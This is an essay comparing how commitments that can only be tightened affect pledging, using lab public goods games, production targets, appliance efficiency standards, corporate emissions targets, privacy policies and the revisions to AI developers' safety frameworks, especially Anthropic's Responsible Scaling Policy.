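If players hold back for fear of being the only one with a high contribution, a commitment that binds the whole group at once should raise contributions. An experiment by Chen and Komorita in 1994 supports this. Contributions reached as much as 73% of players' money when a player's pledge bound everyone in the group to the same amount, compared with 36% when it bound only the player who made it.

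*Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect in the voluntary provision* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) added a group minimum to the never-lower rule. Before each game, each of the four players proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became the group's minimum. This was only a recommendation in some groups, but in others it was binding, so everyone had to contribute at least that much in the first period. From the second period on, nobody in either kind of group could contribute less than they had in the previous period.

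With a binding minimum, even a selfish player has no reason to propose less than 90. If hers is the lowest proposal, raising it makes the other three contribute more. If someone else has proposed less, her own proposal makes no difference.

The table shows average cooperation rates, on the same scale as before.

| Rule | Groups | First game | Fifth game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 39 | 46.1% | 31.4% | 38.1% |
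| Never lower | 37 | 34.7% | 19.1% | 24.5% |
| Never lower, recommended minimum | 18 | 48.6% | 30.3% | 34.4% |
| Never lower, binding minimum | 22 | 41.9% | 54.8% | 49.3% |

The binding minimum doubled cooperation compared with the never-lower rule alone (p = 0.0002). It also did somewhat better than free choice, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.095). The recommended minimum worked about as well as the binding one in the first two games, but then players began to ignore it. For each member who contributed less than the recommendation, the group's next minimum was about 8 percentage points lower. Players who had complied at the beginning cut back most in response.

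Across all games, cooperation was about 10 points higher with a recommended minimum, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Alt and colleagues conclude that a recommended minimum does not help, though with only 18 groups their experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The researchers had trouble recruiting during the pandemic, so for the first two rows they reused 57 groups from Gallier and Sturm's experiment and added 19 of their own. In the new groups alone, opening contributions were again lower under the never-lower rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence about the binding minimum but adds little to the case that a one-way rule lowers contributions.

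Players agreed on a minimum before they contributed, so their contributions can also be compared with their promises. Groups with a binding minimum agreed on an average of 32% and contributed 44% in the first period, an overhang of 12 percentage points. In groups with a recommended minimum, the overhang was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. By the fifth game, these groups were contributing 9 points less than they had agreed.

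The overhang has a simpler cause than under-pledging, even though players seemed to under-pledge when promises were enforceable and over-pledge when they were not. The lowest proposal set the minimum, so players who had proposed more could exceed it without having held anything back. Enforcement did not lower the agreed minimums either. They were about the same in the first game whether or not they were binding, and by the third game the binding ones were significantly higher. Players seem to have promised more under enforcement because it bound everyone else too.

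### Building up in small steps

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling suggested a different way for people to commit themselves safely. He imagined two people who would each give a large sum to the Red Cross, but only if the other did the same. If they take turns giving small amounts, and each waits for the other to match the last gift before giving more, neither ever risks more than one small gift.

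Some earlier experiments found that one-way rules helped. Players had a short time to adjust their contributions while watching what the others did, and only the amounts that stood when time ran out counted. Dorsey ran the first of these experiments in 1992 and found that players contributed more when they could only raise their contributions, at least in a version of the game where the group had to reach a threshold.

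In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (2001), Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues had ten groups of five students play ten 90-second rounds. The screen showed everyone's current contribution, updated five times a second. In half the groups, players could raise or lower their contributions, and in the other half they could only raise them, one token at a time.

Average contributions did not differ significantly between the two rules (p = 0.27), but contributions fell from round to round when players could take tokens back and held fairly steady when they could not.

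In a second experiment, players saw only the lowest or the highest contribution in their group. The one-way rule worked best when they saw the lowest, because they then knew that everyone had committed at least that much. Three of the five groups in this condition reached between 60% and 100% of the maximum in the later rounds. In the most successful group, players kept about one token ahead of the lowest contributor until everyone had contributed all their tokens. In the other two groups, contributions fell below 10%. One player in one of those groups gave nothing in seven of the ten rounds, so the lowest contribution shown to the group in those rounds stayed at zero.

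These results are fragile because each condition had only five groups. They also don't contradict Gallier and Sturm's, because the one-way rule constrained players differently in the two games. In the real-time game, a player who added a token and saw nobody follow could stop there, having risked only that token. The commitment lasted at most 90 seconds, and everyone started again from zero in the next round. In Gallier and Sturm's game, players chose an opening amount without seeing the others' choices, and that amount became their minimum for four more periods.

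Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, varied the size of the steps and the one-way rule separately. They had 92 groups of four play five rounds of the simple game in which each unit contributed pays half a unit to everyone in the group. In half the groups, players made one contribution per round. In the other half, they made five in sequence and could not take back what they had already put in during that round. Within each half, half the groups also had a rule that a player's total could not fall from one round to the next.

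| Decisions per round | Rule between rounds | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Free choice | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One | Never lower | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five | Free choice | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five | Never lower | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

Splitting each round into five decisions roughly doubled contributions under both rules (p < 0.001). Players began cautiously, with an average of 17.7 units in the first decision under free choice, and kept adding as they saw others do the same. Differences between players were also much smaller at each decision, partly because each decision involved less money, so players had less to resent.

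The never-lower rule reduced opening contributions by more than 20 units whether players made one decision per round or five. Small steps therefore raise contributions but do not remove the caution caused by a minimum that carries over into later rounds.

Unlike in the earlier experiment, the rule did not reduce average contributions. The difference was 2.8 units with one decision per round (p = 0.54) and 1.1 units with five (p = 0.88). One likely reason is that contributions fell further without the rule than they had in the earlier experiment. In the 2024 study, free-choice groups that made one decision per round were contributing only 11 units by the end, so the rule could prevent a steep decline. Gallier and Sturm's free-choice groups were still contributing about 36. Under the never-lower rule, average contributions were similar in the two experiments, at about 29 and 32 units.

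The researchers used simulations to estimate roughly how low opening contributions can go before the rule reduces the total. They filled groups with equal numbers of free-riders and players who respond to what others give. The rule left total contributions unchanged if the responsive players opened with about 41% of what they would have offered under free choice. Higher openings raised the total, and lower ones reduced it. The real players opened with 45%, close to the level at which the rule made no difference in the simulations.

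### Committing yourself and protecting what others gave

Gallier and Sturm worked on all three experiments that carried a minimum from one period to the next, so evidence from other researchers is valuable. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*, also found that players contributed less in the early periods of a repeated game when they could not reverse their contributions. An initial gap between two players tended to last, so the outcome was less equal as well as less efficient.

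Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, found the opposite for a public good that accumulates over time, such as a road network. The stock settled at a higher level when players could only add to it than when they could also withdraw from it. This makes sense if players hesitate to add to a stock that others may draw down, because a one-way rule protects contributions already made. In Gallier and Sturm's game, past contributions were safe under every rule, so the one-way rule only restricted what a player could do next.

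### What the players could not do

The experimenters decided which groups played under which rule, so the rule caused the low opening contributions. Its effect on total contributions is less certain, since the total fell in one experiment and stayed about the same in another.

The experiments are less informative about slack, because in most of them a player's contribution is both what she promises and what she does. A government can charge a low tariff without lowering its ceiling, but a player under the never-lower rule cannot be generous provisionally, since whatever she contributes becomes her new minimum. A one-way rule that applied only to promises might reduce actual contributions less than these experiments suggest, and create more overhang.

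The software also rejected any lower number, a restriction unlike any that a government or company faces. Gallier and Sturm point out that countries can leave an agreement, and that their design assumes perfect compliance, identical players and a rule imposed from outside. Participants did not have to estimate how a court or an angry public would react to a retreat, so the experiments compare unrestricted retreat with no retreat and leave out everything in between.

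Players also submitted only a number. They could not add conditions, choose a flattering baseline or use vague wording, so they could protect themselves only by contributing less.

Participants chose anonymously, so nobody could praise them for a large first contribution or criticize them for a small one, and a bad decision cost them a few euros. Larger stakes might make people more cautious, but governments and companies also have time to negotiate and can find out what the others intend before they commit.

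## Low targets and guarded promises inside companies

In most of the laboratory games, players could not promise one thing and do another. A company manager can, which gives her two ways to keep next year's demands low. Suppose she could sell 120 machines this year. She might promise her board 100 and sell 120, in which case she has under-pledged and the extra 20 are overhang. Or she might promise 100 and sell only 100, so that the board never learns she could have sold more. This leaves no overhang, but the company loses 20 sales.

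How a manager can keep next year's target low depends on how the board sets it. If the board starts from what she promised last year, a low promise is enough, and she can sell as much as she likes. If it starts from what she sold, she has to sell less. WTO members are in a position like the first, since they can charge low tariffs for decades and keep their high ceilings because nobody resets a ceiling to match the tariff charged.

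Soviet planners used a factory's current output to set its next target. In a 1957 study, Joseph Berliner named this practice the ratchet principle and described how managers responded to it. In 1980 Martin Weitzman analysed the incentive problem it creates, in which a manager has to weigh the reward for doing well now against the harder target that will follow. Gallier and Sturm, who trace this history, describe the result as workers "masquerading" as less productive than they are. A planner who follows the ratchet principle may also lower a target after a bad year, so it is not a one-way rule.

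### Bonuses and next year's target

Managers care a great deal whether a target can come down again. In an invented example, a manager earns $100 for each machine she sells above her target and loses $100 for each one below it. Her target equals her usual sales. This year she could sell ten extra machines, but she knows the board would then raise her target by half the excess, or five machines. She expects to sell the usual number in each of the next four years.

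If the board also lowers the target by half of any shortfall, the higher target costs her $500 in the next year, then $250, $125 and $62.50. The ten extra sales earn her $1,000 and cost her $937.50, so she has almost no reason to make the effort. If the target never comes down, she loses $500 in each of the four years, or $2,000 in total, and would be better off turning the customers away.

Evidence from real bonus plans suggests that uncertainty and bargaining both affect how hard targets are. Kim, Matějka and Park (2023), in *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty*, measured the difficulty of earnings targets in annual bonus plans at the start of the year. Targets tended to be easier where markets were more uncertain, where companies had more reason to fear losing executives, and where the chief executive was hard to remove.

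The link with uncertainty fits the insurance motive, while the other two links seem better explained by bargaining power. None of the three shows that executives hid what they could do.

Gallier and Sturm cite more direct evidence of ratcheting, a 2016 study by Macartney that detected it in field data on schemes that hold schools accountable for their results. They also cite laboratory evidence that workers on piece rates restrict their output when they face no competition. Competition might discourage holding back, because a company that withholds its best product risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't.

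### Televisions that set their own standard

Japan tested this on a large scale with its Top Runner Program, which has regulated the energy use of appliances since 1998. To set a standard, the government finds the most efficient product on sale and makes its efficiency the minimum for everything sold from a later target year. A manufacturer that launched an unusually efficient television could therefore make it harder to sell its own cheaper models a few years later.

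Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, studied the television efficiency standard that the government set around February 2009 and enforced from April 2012. They had sales data on 854 models from April 2008 to March 2012, and focused on six domestic manufacturers that sold 97% of televisions. The standard applied to the average efficiency of the televisions each company sold, but the researchers treated it as a minimum for every model because few models fell below it as the deadline approached.

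The efficiency of the best new models jumped at about the time the government fixed the standard, and a statistical test confirmed the jump. We would expect this if manufacturers had held back their best designs until launching them could no longer raise the standard.

The jump was visible only in full-HD televisions. A technical advance that happened to reach full-HD sets in early 2009 could have produced the same pattern, so Amano and Ohashi also estimated what the manufacturers would have done without the prospect of regulation. They built a model of the market from data on prices, costs and consumer demand. In its simulations, every manufacturer offered less efficient full-HD televisions than it would have if it had considered only current profits.

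For the other televisions, a few efficient manufacturers offered the best products they could regardless of the regulation. Amano and Ohashi explain that the technology was mature and already cheap, so by offering worse products these manufacturers would have lost more in immediate sales than they would have gained later from a looser standard.

A manufacturer might also have wanted a strict standard if meeting it would hurt its rivals more. To test this, the researchers simulated a standard 10% stricter than the real one and varied who had to meet it. The table shows the average effect on yearly profits for the companies that had been selling the most efficient models, in one representative group of each type.

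| Who has to meet the stricter standard | Full-HD televisions | Other televisions |
|---|---|---|
| Every company | −$6.42 million | −$19.06 million |
| Only the company itself | −$6.37 million | −$18.84 million |
| Only its rivals | −$0.015 million | −$0.195 million |

The leading company lost a little even when only its rivals had to comply with the standard. It could charge slightly more because some of the rivals' inefficient models disappeared, but the rivals replaced them with efficient televisions at fairly low prices and took some of its customers. No company therefore had a competitive reason to push for a higher standard.

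These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, such as that companies expected the final standard to match the best television launched so far, and that customers did not delay buying in the hope of a better one. The sales data cover only ten months before the government set the standard. Still, the timing of the jump and the simulations are both consistent with companies holding back deliberately, which is the most likely explanation for the full-HD models.

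Televisions then overtook the standard. On a scale where 100% means exactly meeting it, the average new model scored 74.5% in 2008 and 140.2% in 2011. Much of the large overhang visible in 2011 came from rapid technical progress after the government had fixed the standard. The companies had held back earlier, when there was no standard to compare their products with.

Holding back may delay efficient products more than it prevents them. Michaelis and Ziesemer (2015) analysed a similar rule in a theoretical model with two companies and two periods. Both companies offered less efficient products before the regulator set the standard, but the effect reversed afterwards, so total energy consumption over the two periods did not change. The delay also makes the standard look more effective than it is. Amano and Ohashi point out that anyone who compares efficiency just before and just after the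 government sets the standard will count the release of held-back models as an improvement.

Companies can also understate to regulators what they are able to do. Amano and Ohashi recall that American car manufacturers called the emissions limits of the 1970 Clean Air Act impossible to meet. Two months after the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to extend the deadlines, a major manufacturer announced that it would be able to meet the limits. Amano and Ohashi presume that the industry already had the technology, but selling a car that met the limits would have disproved its claim.

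### Emissions targets that disappear

Companies choose their own voluntary emissions targets, and most can drop them without breaking any law. By the end of 2022, 3,904 companies had set one. If companies keep targets low because they fear being held to them, these voluntary targets should be more ambitious than targets that carry a penalty.

Hard targets do not seem to discourage companies from trying to meet them. *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016) used companies' emissions reports to the Carbon Disclosure Project, now called CDP, and found that companies with more difficult targets got a higher percentage of the way to meeting them. The percentage measures progress toward a target, not whether the company met it. If one company promises a 40% cut and manages 30%, and another promises 10% and manages 5%, both miss their targets, but the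 first has completed three quarters of its target and the second has completed half.

Difficult targets may have made companies work harder, or companies that already knew how to cut emissions may have chosen difficult targets. If difficult targets made companies work harder, a company that under-pledges will also cut less than it could have. The link between difficulty and completion was weaker where companies offered monetary incentives, so paying people to meet a hard target did not make the target more effective.

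Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020 (*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025). Of these, 633 reported meeting their target and 88 reported missing it. The researchers could find no outcome for the other 320, or 31%.

Finnair, Finland's national airline, was among the companies whose targets disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline's 2020 financial statements did not mention its climate target for that year. By then Finnair had set new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Setting a later, larger target can let a company drop an old one while appearing more ambitious.

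Companies that missed their targets seldom drew attention to it. Lu and colleagues found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, but only 26 reports acknowledged that the company had not fully met its target, and only 16 used words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about missing its target. The press covered three of the failures, all of which the companies had already admitted in their own reports. The researchers found no press coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

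Companies that missed a target faced no detectable penalty. Their share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly, and they saw no significant worsening in shareholder proposals, the tone of press coverage or environmental ratings. Setting a new target, by contrast, attracted wide coverage, and rating agencies treated it as good news.

When companies get credit for promising and face no penalty for failing, the simple model of pledging predicts that they will promise far more than they can deliver. The results do not fit this prediction well. Only 12% of the companies that reported an outcome had missed their targets, which in the model corresponds to a cost of retreat of about 8. If all 320 unreported outcomes were also failures, the failure rate would be 39% and the cost of retreat about 2.6. Both costs are above 2, the level at which a party promises exactly what it expects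 to do.

The mismatch most likely arises because the model assumes that a company gets more credit for every extra unit it pledges. If newspapers and rating agencies reward a company for having a target and hardly notice how demanding it is, the company can choose an easy one and get the same praise. It would then under-pledge even though missing the target carries no penalty. Companies may also have expected a penalty that never came, or have cut their emissions more than they thought they could. The success rate alone can't show which of these happened.

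Long-term targets give companies even more leeway. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) consider why companies with net-zero targets may change little in the near term. One explanation is greenwash, in which a company announces a target to satisfy its critics without intending to change much. Another is hedging, in which a company intends to reach net zero but puts off expensive decisions until it knows whether governments are serious about climate policy and whether clean technology will get cheaper. This is the option value of waiting again, except that the company makes the large promise first and postpones the action.

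### Privacy policies the law can enforce

The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has encouraged companies to publish privacy policies since the 1990s. Each company writes its own policy, but if it doesn't follow it, the FTC can charge the company with deceiving its customers.

In 2004 the FTC brought its first case over a significant change to a privacy policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, had promised on its website not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. According to the FTC, it began renting out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in April 2003, along with their children's age ranges and gender. Two months later it rewrote the policy to say that it would provide information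 to "reputable companies" from time to time. It did not tell existing customers, and it went on renting out the information it had collected under the old promise.

The FTC alleged that the original promise had been false and that applying the new terms to old information was unfair. Howard Beales, who directed the agency's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) explains that the company may not apply a significant change in its policy to information it already holds unless customers actively agree.

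This restriction is narrower than a one-way rule. A company can still weaken its policy for information it collects later, but the new policy does not release it from what it promised about information it already has. Retreat therefore becomes harder as the company collects more.

Gateway had to give up only $4,608, its profit from renting out the data. A company can lose much more if it needs consent, because most people never change a default setting. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of having their data used to train AI models. If as few people opt in, a company that has to ask permission will lose the use of most of its old data.

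FTC staff applied the same principle to AI in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), warning that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it started using customers' data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning was about existing law and did not create a new rule. Staff also wrote that companies make strict promises in the first place because "attractive privacy commitments" bring in users.

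A new company thus has to weigh those extra users against the uses of data it may be giving up. It may not know what its data will be worth in five years, or for what purpose, but every strict promise it makes now will still apply to the data it gathers in the meantime. A cautious lawyer would advise it to reserve broad rights at the start, even if it has no plans to use them.

The risk of being caught may be too small to make companies that cautious. In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match. The agency alleged that OkCupid had given another company access to nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its privacy policy, and that OkCupid and Match had tried to conceal this since September 2014. The settlement forbids them to misrepresent how they handle personal information, but the announcement mentions no payment. When enforcement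 comes more than a decade late, companies have little reason to promise less.

### Whether companies responded with guarded wording

Companies tend to leave out promises that would restrict them. In *Understanding Privacy Policies*, Marotta-Wurgler (2016) examined 261 policies from seven markets and found that terms were less likely to appear if they imposed costs on the company or constrained what it could do. The average policy complied with 39% of the FTC's 2012 guidelines, and she found no evidence that companies had updated their policies in response. Fear of liability could explain this behavior, but so could wanting to use the data.

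Comparing what companies promise with what they do helps to tell these apart. Ramadorai, Uettwiller and Walther (*The Market for Data Privacy*, 2019) collected the privacy policies of 4,078 American companies and checked their websites for cookies that let third parties track visitors. A legal expert read a tenth of the policies and scored them, partly on how clearly they explained what might happen to people's data and what users could do about it. The researchers then trained a program to score the rest.

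Companies with the clearest policies in this legal sense were more likely to share data with third parties. Their policies were also longer and harder to read. The researchers explain this with a model in which a sound policy reduces the legal risk of sharing data, so companies that share more benefit more from paying lawyers to write one.

If that is right, the threat of liability leads companies to spell out their rights more carefully rather than describe them vaguely. It also leaves a smaller gap between what they promise and what they do than the wording might suggest. A company that reserves the right to share data and then shares it has made a weak promise, but it has not under-pledged. But the pattern is only a correlation, and company size could explain it, since large companies tend to have better lawyers and use more tracking cookies.

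Privacy policies for AI services have grown longer and remain vague. Tao and colleagues collected 74 versions of privacy policies from nine AI developers, up to August 2025, including 22 from OpenAI and 13 from Anthropic. The policies were about 54% longer than those for traditional software. Some developers had replaced references to specific laws with broader phrases, which makes it harder to tell which rules a company accepts.

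The researchers measured vagueness by counting words from a published list of obscuring adjectives and adverbs. The count shows how a policy reads, but not how much a court would let the company do. They also compared 3,463 changes between versions with a timeline of industry events, and concluded that product launches and regulatory action were the main reasons for changes. A developer that adds voice or image features has to describe new kinds of data, so a longer policy isn't necessarily more defensive.

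Regulation in general seems to make privacy policies harder to read. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) found that readability declined between 1996 and 2021, particularly around the introduction of new privacy laws. But some of those laws penalise vagueness. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million after finding, among other things, that the company had not told users clearly enough how it processed their data. A company that operates in both Europe and the United States therefore faces pressure both to disclose more and to promise less.

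None of these studies isolates the effect of the rule against retroactive changes. The rule has applied to companies across the American economy since 2004, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of similar companies that remained free to weaken old promises. They would also need to know what each company planned to do with its data when it wrote its policy. Outsiders can observe tracking cookies but not a company's plans for the messages and photos on its own servers.

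## The first AI safety frameworks and what became of them

An AI developer writes its own safety framework and can change it without anyone else's consent. If this makes it easy to back out of commitments, the simple model of pledging predicts that developers promised too much in their first frameworks. If developers expected critics to punish any loosening, they should have promised less than they planned to do. Anthropic's framework is the best evidence, because the company has revised it most often and one of its staff has publicly explained why.

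### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy set out AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its best model of the time, Claude 2, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and operate without human help.

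Each level had its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so well that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and a hostile government could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing the model, the company had to have experts attack it and find no risk of catastrophe. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would pause training or delay release.

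Anthropic did not make this pause commitment depend on its rivals. In a footnote, it ruled out treating a model as less dangerous because other companies' models already posed the same danger, since that could start a "race to the bottom". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

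Anthropic left little slack in the policy when it wrote it, which suggests that it was not trying to make a pledge it was sure to beat. The level 2 safeguards overlapped heavily with what the company already did or had already promised the White House. But it was still preparing the level 3 safeguards, which it expected to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and it warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs.

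Anthropic was more cautious about the distant future. It defined only the first three levels and promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model, as a party might wait to learn more before committing itself. But its pause commitment already covered the undefined levels, so it had promised to meet standards it had not yet written.

### Two ways to retreat

Anthropic said from the start that it expected to correct the policy's existing levels as well as add new ones. It could make these changes without persuading anyone else, unlike a government that wants to raise a tariff ceiling.

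Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. METR had recommended such a clause in 2023, but with demanding conditions. A developer could carry on only if it thought the risks from its rivals were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

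In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor had equally dangerous models without equivalent protection, because its own models would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Other developers have similar provisions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists several:

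- OpenAI may take competitors' safeguards into account when it decides whether its own are adequate.
- Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose.
- Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

These clauses protect a company from losing ground to a less careful rival. But if one company lowers its standards, the others can cite that as a reason to lower theirs, and each company decides for itself whether a clause's condition has been met.

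Anthropic rewrote its policy rather than keep its ambitious pledge and use the escape clause when needed, as it could have done if such clauses worked as insurance. Karnofsky feared that invoking the clause would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, without anyone reacting. He also doubted that Anthropic could convince anyone of the danger. It had introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A clause that requires a company to raise the alarm is of little use during a long period when the company can't prove either safety or danger.

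### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first framework, a "beta" version, in December 2023, promising to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models and to run a dedicated programme for spotting new kinds of risk. The April 2025 version left outside testing largely to OpenAI's discretion, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change these documents. OpenAI's own twelve-item list of changes did not include this one. OpenAI did disclose a new clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones.

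Google DeepMind followed with its framework in May 2024. Its later revisions show how a developer can weaken its commitments by making them less precise. In version 2.0, it set one threshold at the point where AI made AI research progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024. In version 3.0, it compared progress with unspecified "historical rates" and dropped the 2x example. It also replaced the names of the three internal councils that would review decisions with "appropriate governance function".

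### What Anthropic removed and added in February 2026

Anthropic had already loosened its policy several times. In October 2024 it extended the interval that could trigger a full round of tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. In May 2025, the month it put the level 3 safeguards into effect, it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders.

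Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still opens by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that unconditional commitment. The company now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, for example, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that not even a leading state could steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research projects, monitor its internal work more closely and publish what it finds.

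Anthropic's stated reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers might set the pace. The company added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still provides for delay in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will match their safety measures before going ahead. Both pledges are conditional, like the European Union's offer of a 30% emissions cut.

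Anthropic also made new commitments to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. The risk reports will cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk. Outsiders must review some of these reports once models are capable enough. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals already pose similar risks, it must say so in the report. If that argument plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve.

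Two one-way rules remain, and both apply where Anthropic has reason to think it can comply. It promises that its safeguards against basic chemical and biological weapons misuse will stay at least as strong as they are now, which binds it to its current practice. It also says it will try not to make a roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve the goal, but it chose those goals to be achievable and says they are not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) redefines some danger thresholds but keeps this structure.

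### Karnofsky's testimony

Karnofsky's post accompanied version 3.0. He is well placed to explain the retreat because he worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He says he would have sought a "far less ambitious" first design if he had known how people would treat later changes. This is the most direct testimony that expecting AI safety pledges only to get stricter can lead people to pledge less.

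In 2023, however, Karnofsky expected companies to be able to revise their policies, and he supported ambitious ones. The reaction then made retreat harder than he had expected. In the simple model, he chose the high pledge of a party that can retreat easily, and he says that with hindsight he would have chosen the lower pledge of a party that cannot. His account therefore supports the prediction that parties under-pledge when retreat is hard, but he reports over-pledging in 2023.

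Karnofsky says people generally understood the old policy's highest levels to require protecting Anthropic's models from attacks backed by foreign governments. The company's leadership thought it reasonably likely that models would reach those levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar.

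He says he thought from the beginning that security against governments was out of reach if powerful AI came very soon. He supported the goal anyway, partly because he assumed companies would object to anything they could not do, and partly because he thought it useful to agree on what was desirable and "figure something out" later. That approach is reasonable for a first draft but poor for a promise that others will treat as fixed.

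The unreachable goals also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. If it concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a damaging pause. Karnofsky describes feeling enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. Just as Brazil eased its emissions target by revising the baseline, an AI developer could ease its obligations by changing its assessment of a model, and outsiders would find that even harder to check.

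His account serves his interests. He had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and he presents the retreat as fixing a design flaw. He also partly blames weaker promises on the people who object to weakening them, and warns them that further objections will lead to even weaker ones. But he admits that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, that he backed goals he doubted, and that the policy put pressure on risk assessments. These admissions don't flatter him or his employer, so they are more credible than his claim about what he would have done.

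Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic in 2023, so he can say what he would have argued for, but not what the company would have adopted.

Karnofsky's description of how Anthropic wrote version 3.0 is better evidence, because it covers what staff did after learning how hard it was to retreat. For each roadmap goal, they asked who would have to be involved, whether those people thought it was feasible, and in what circumstances the company might regret having promised it. A party asks the last question when it wants insurance against regretting a promise. Karnofsky also says that his experience with a rigid policy made him want fewer commitments whose consequences nobody yet understands.

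Even so, Anthropic had learned since 2023 that people would resent a retreat, and it had also learned much more about what it could achieve. Either lesson could have led it to promise less.

### The critics' reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky posted, disputed that outsiders had misread a flexible policy. He wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to Habryka, they contrasted it with vaguer assurances Anthropic had supposedly given about not speeding up AI progress, and told him to hold the company to its thresholds. He considers the new version a broken promise but exempts Karnofsky from this criticism, having found his statements consistent over the years.

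As an example, he cited an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a different question, whether the policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. He said that it did, and that Anthropic's later changes to the text don't alter that. He added that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by becoming regulation, which he now thinks is extremely unlikely.

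Habryka answered with the analogy of a website that tells a worried user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The statement was true at the time, but the user was asking what would happen to the messages. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar view in the Gateway Learning case.

If Habryka is right about what staff said, Anthropic was getting credit for a binding promise while keeping the right to withdraw it. The simple model predicts over-pledging in those circumstances. Habryka relies on his own recollection of the private conversations, but Anthropic also stressed the pause commitment in its official statements.

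Anthropic's staff may have been sincere. Habryka says he warned them that no company could protect its models from foreign governments without drastic measures, and that they dismissed him and said Anthropic was on course to provide that protection. Those who believed this promised too much out of optimism, rather than because the promise would be easy to withdraw. Karnofsky doubted the goal but supported it anyway. Anthropic may have over-pledged for both reasons, since the people behind the policy had different expectations.

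The promise also misled some people who had no part in writing it. Habryka recalls talking to people who wanted the United States to build powerful AI before China. When he objected that China would steal the models, they pointed to Anthropic's commitment as evidence that someone could prevent the theft.

### Counting what developers changed

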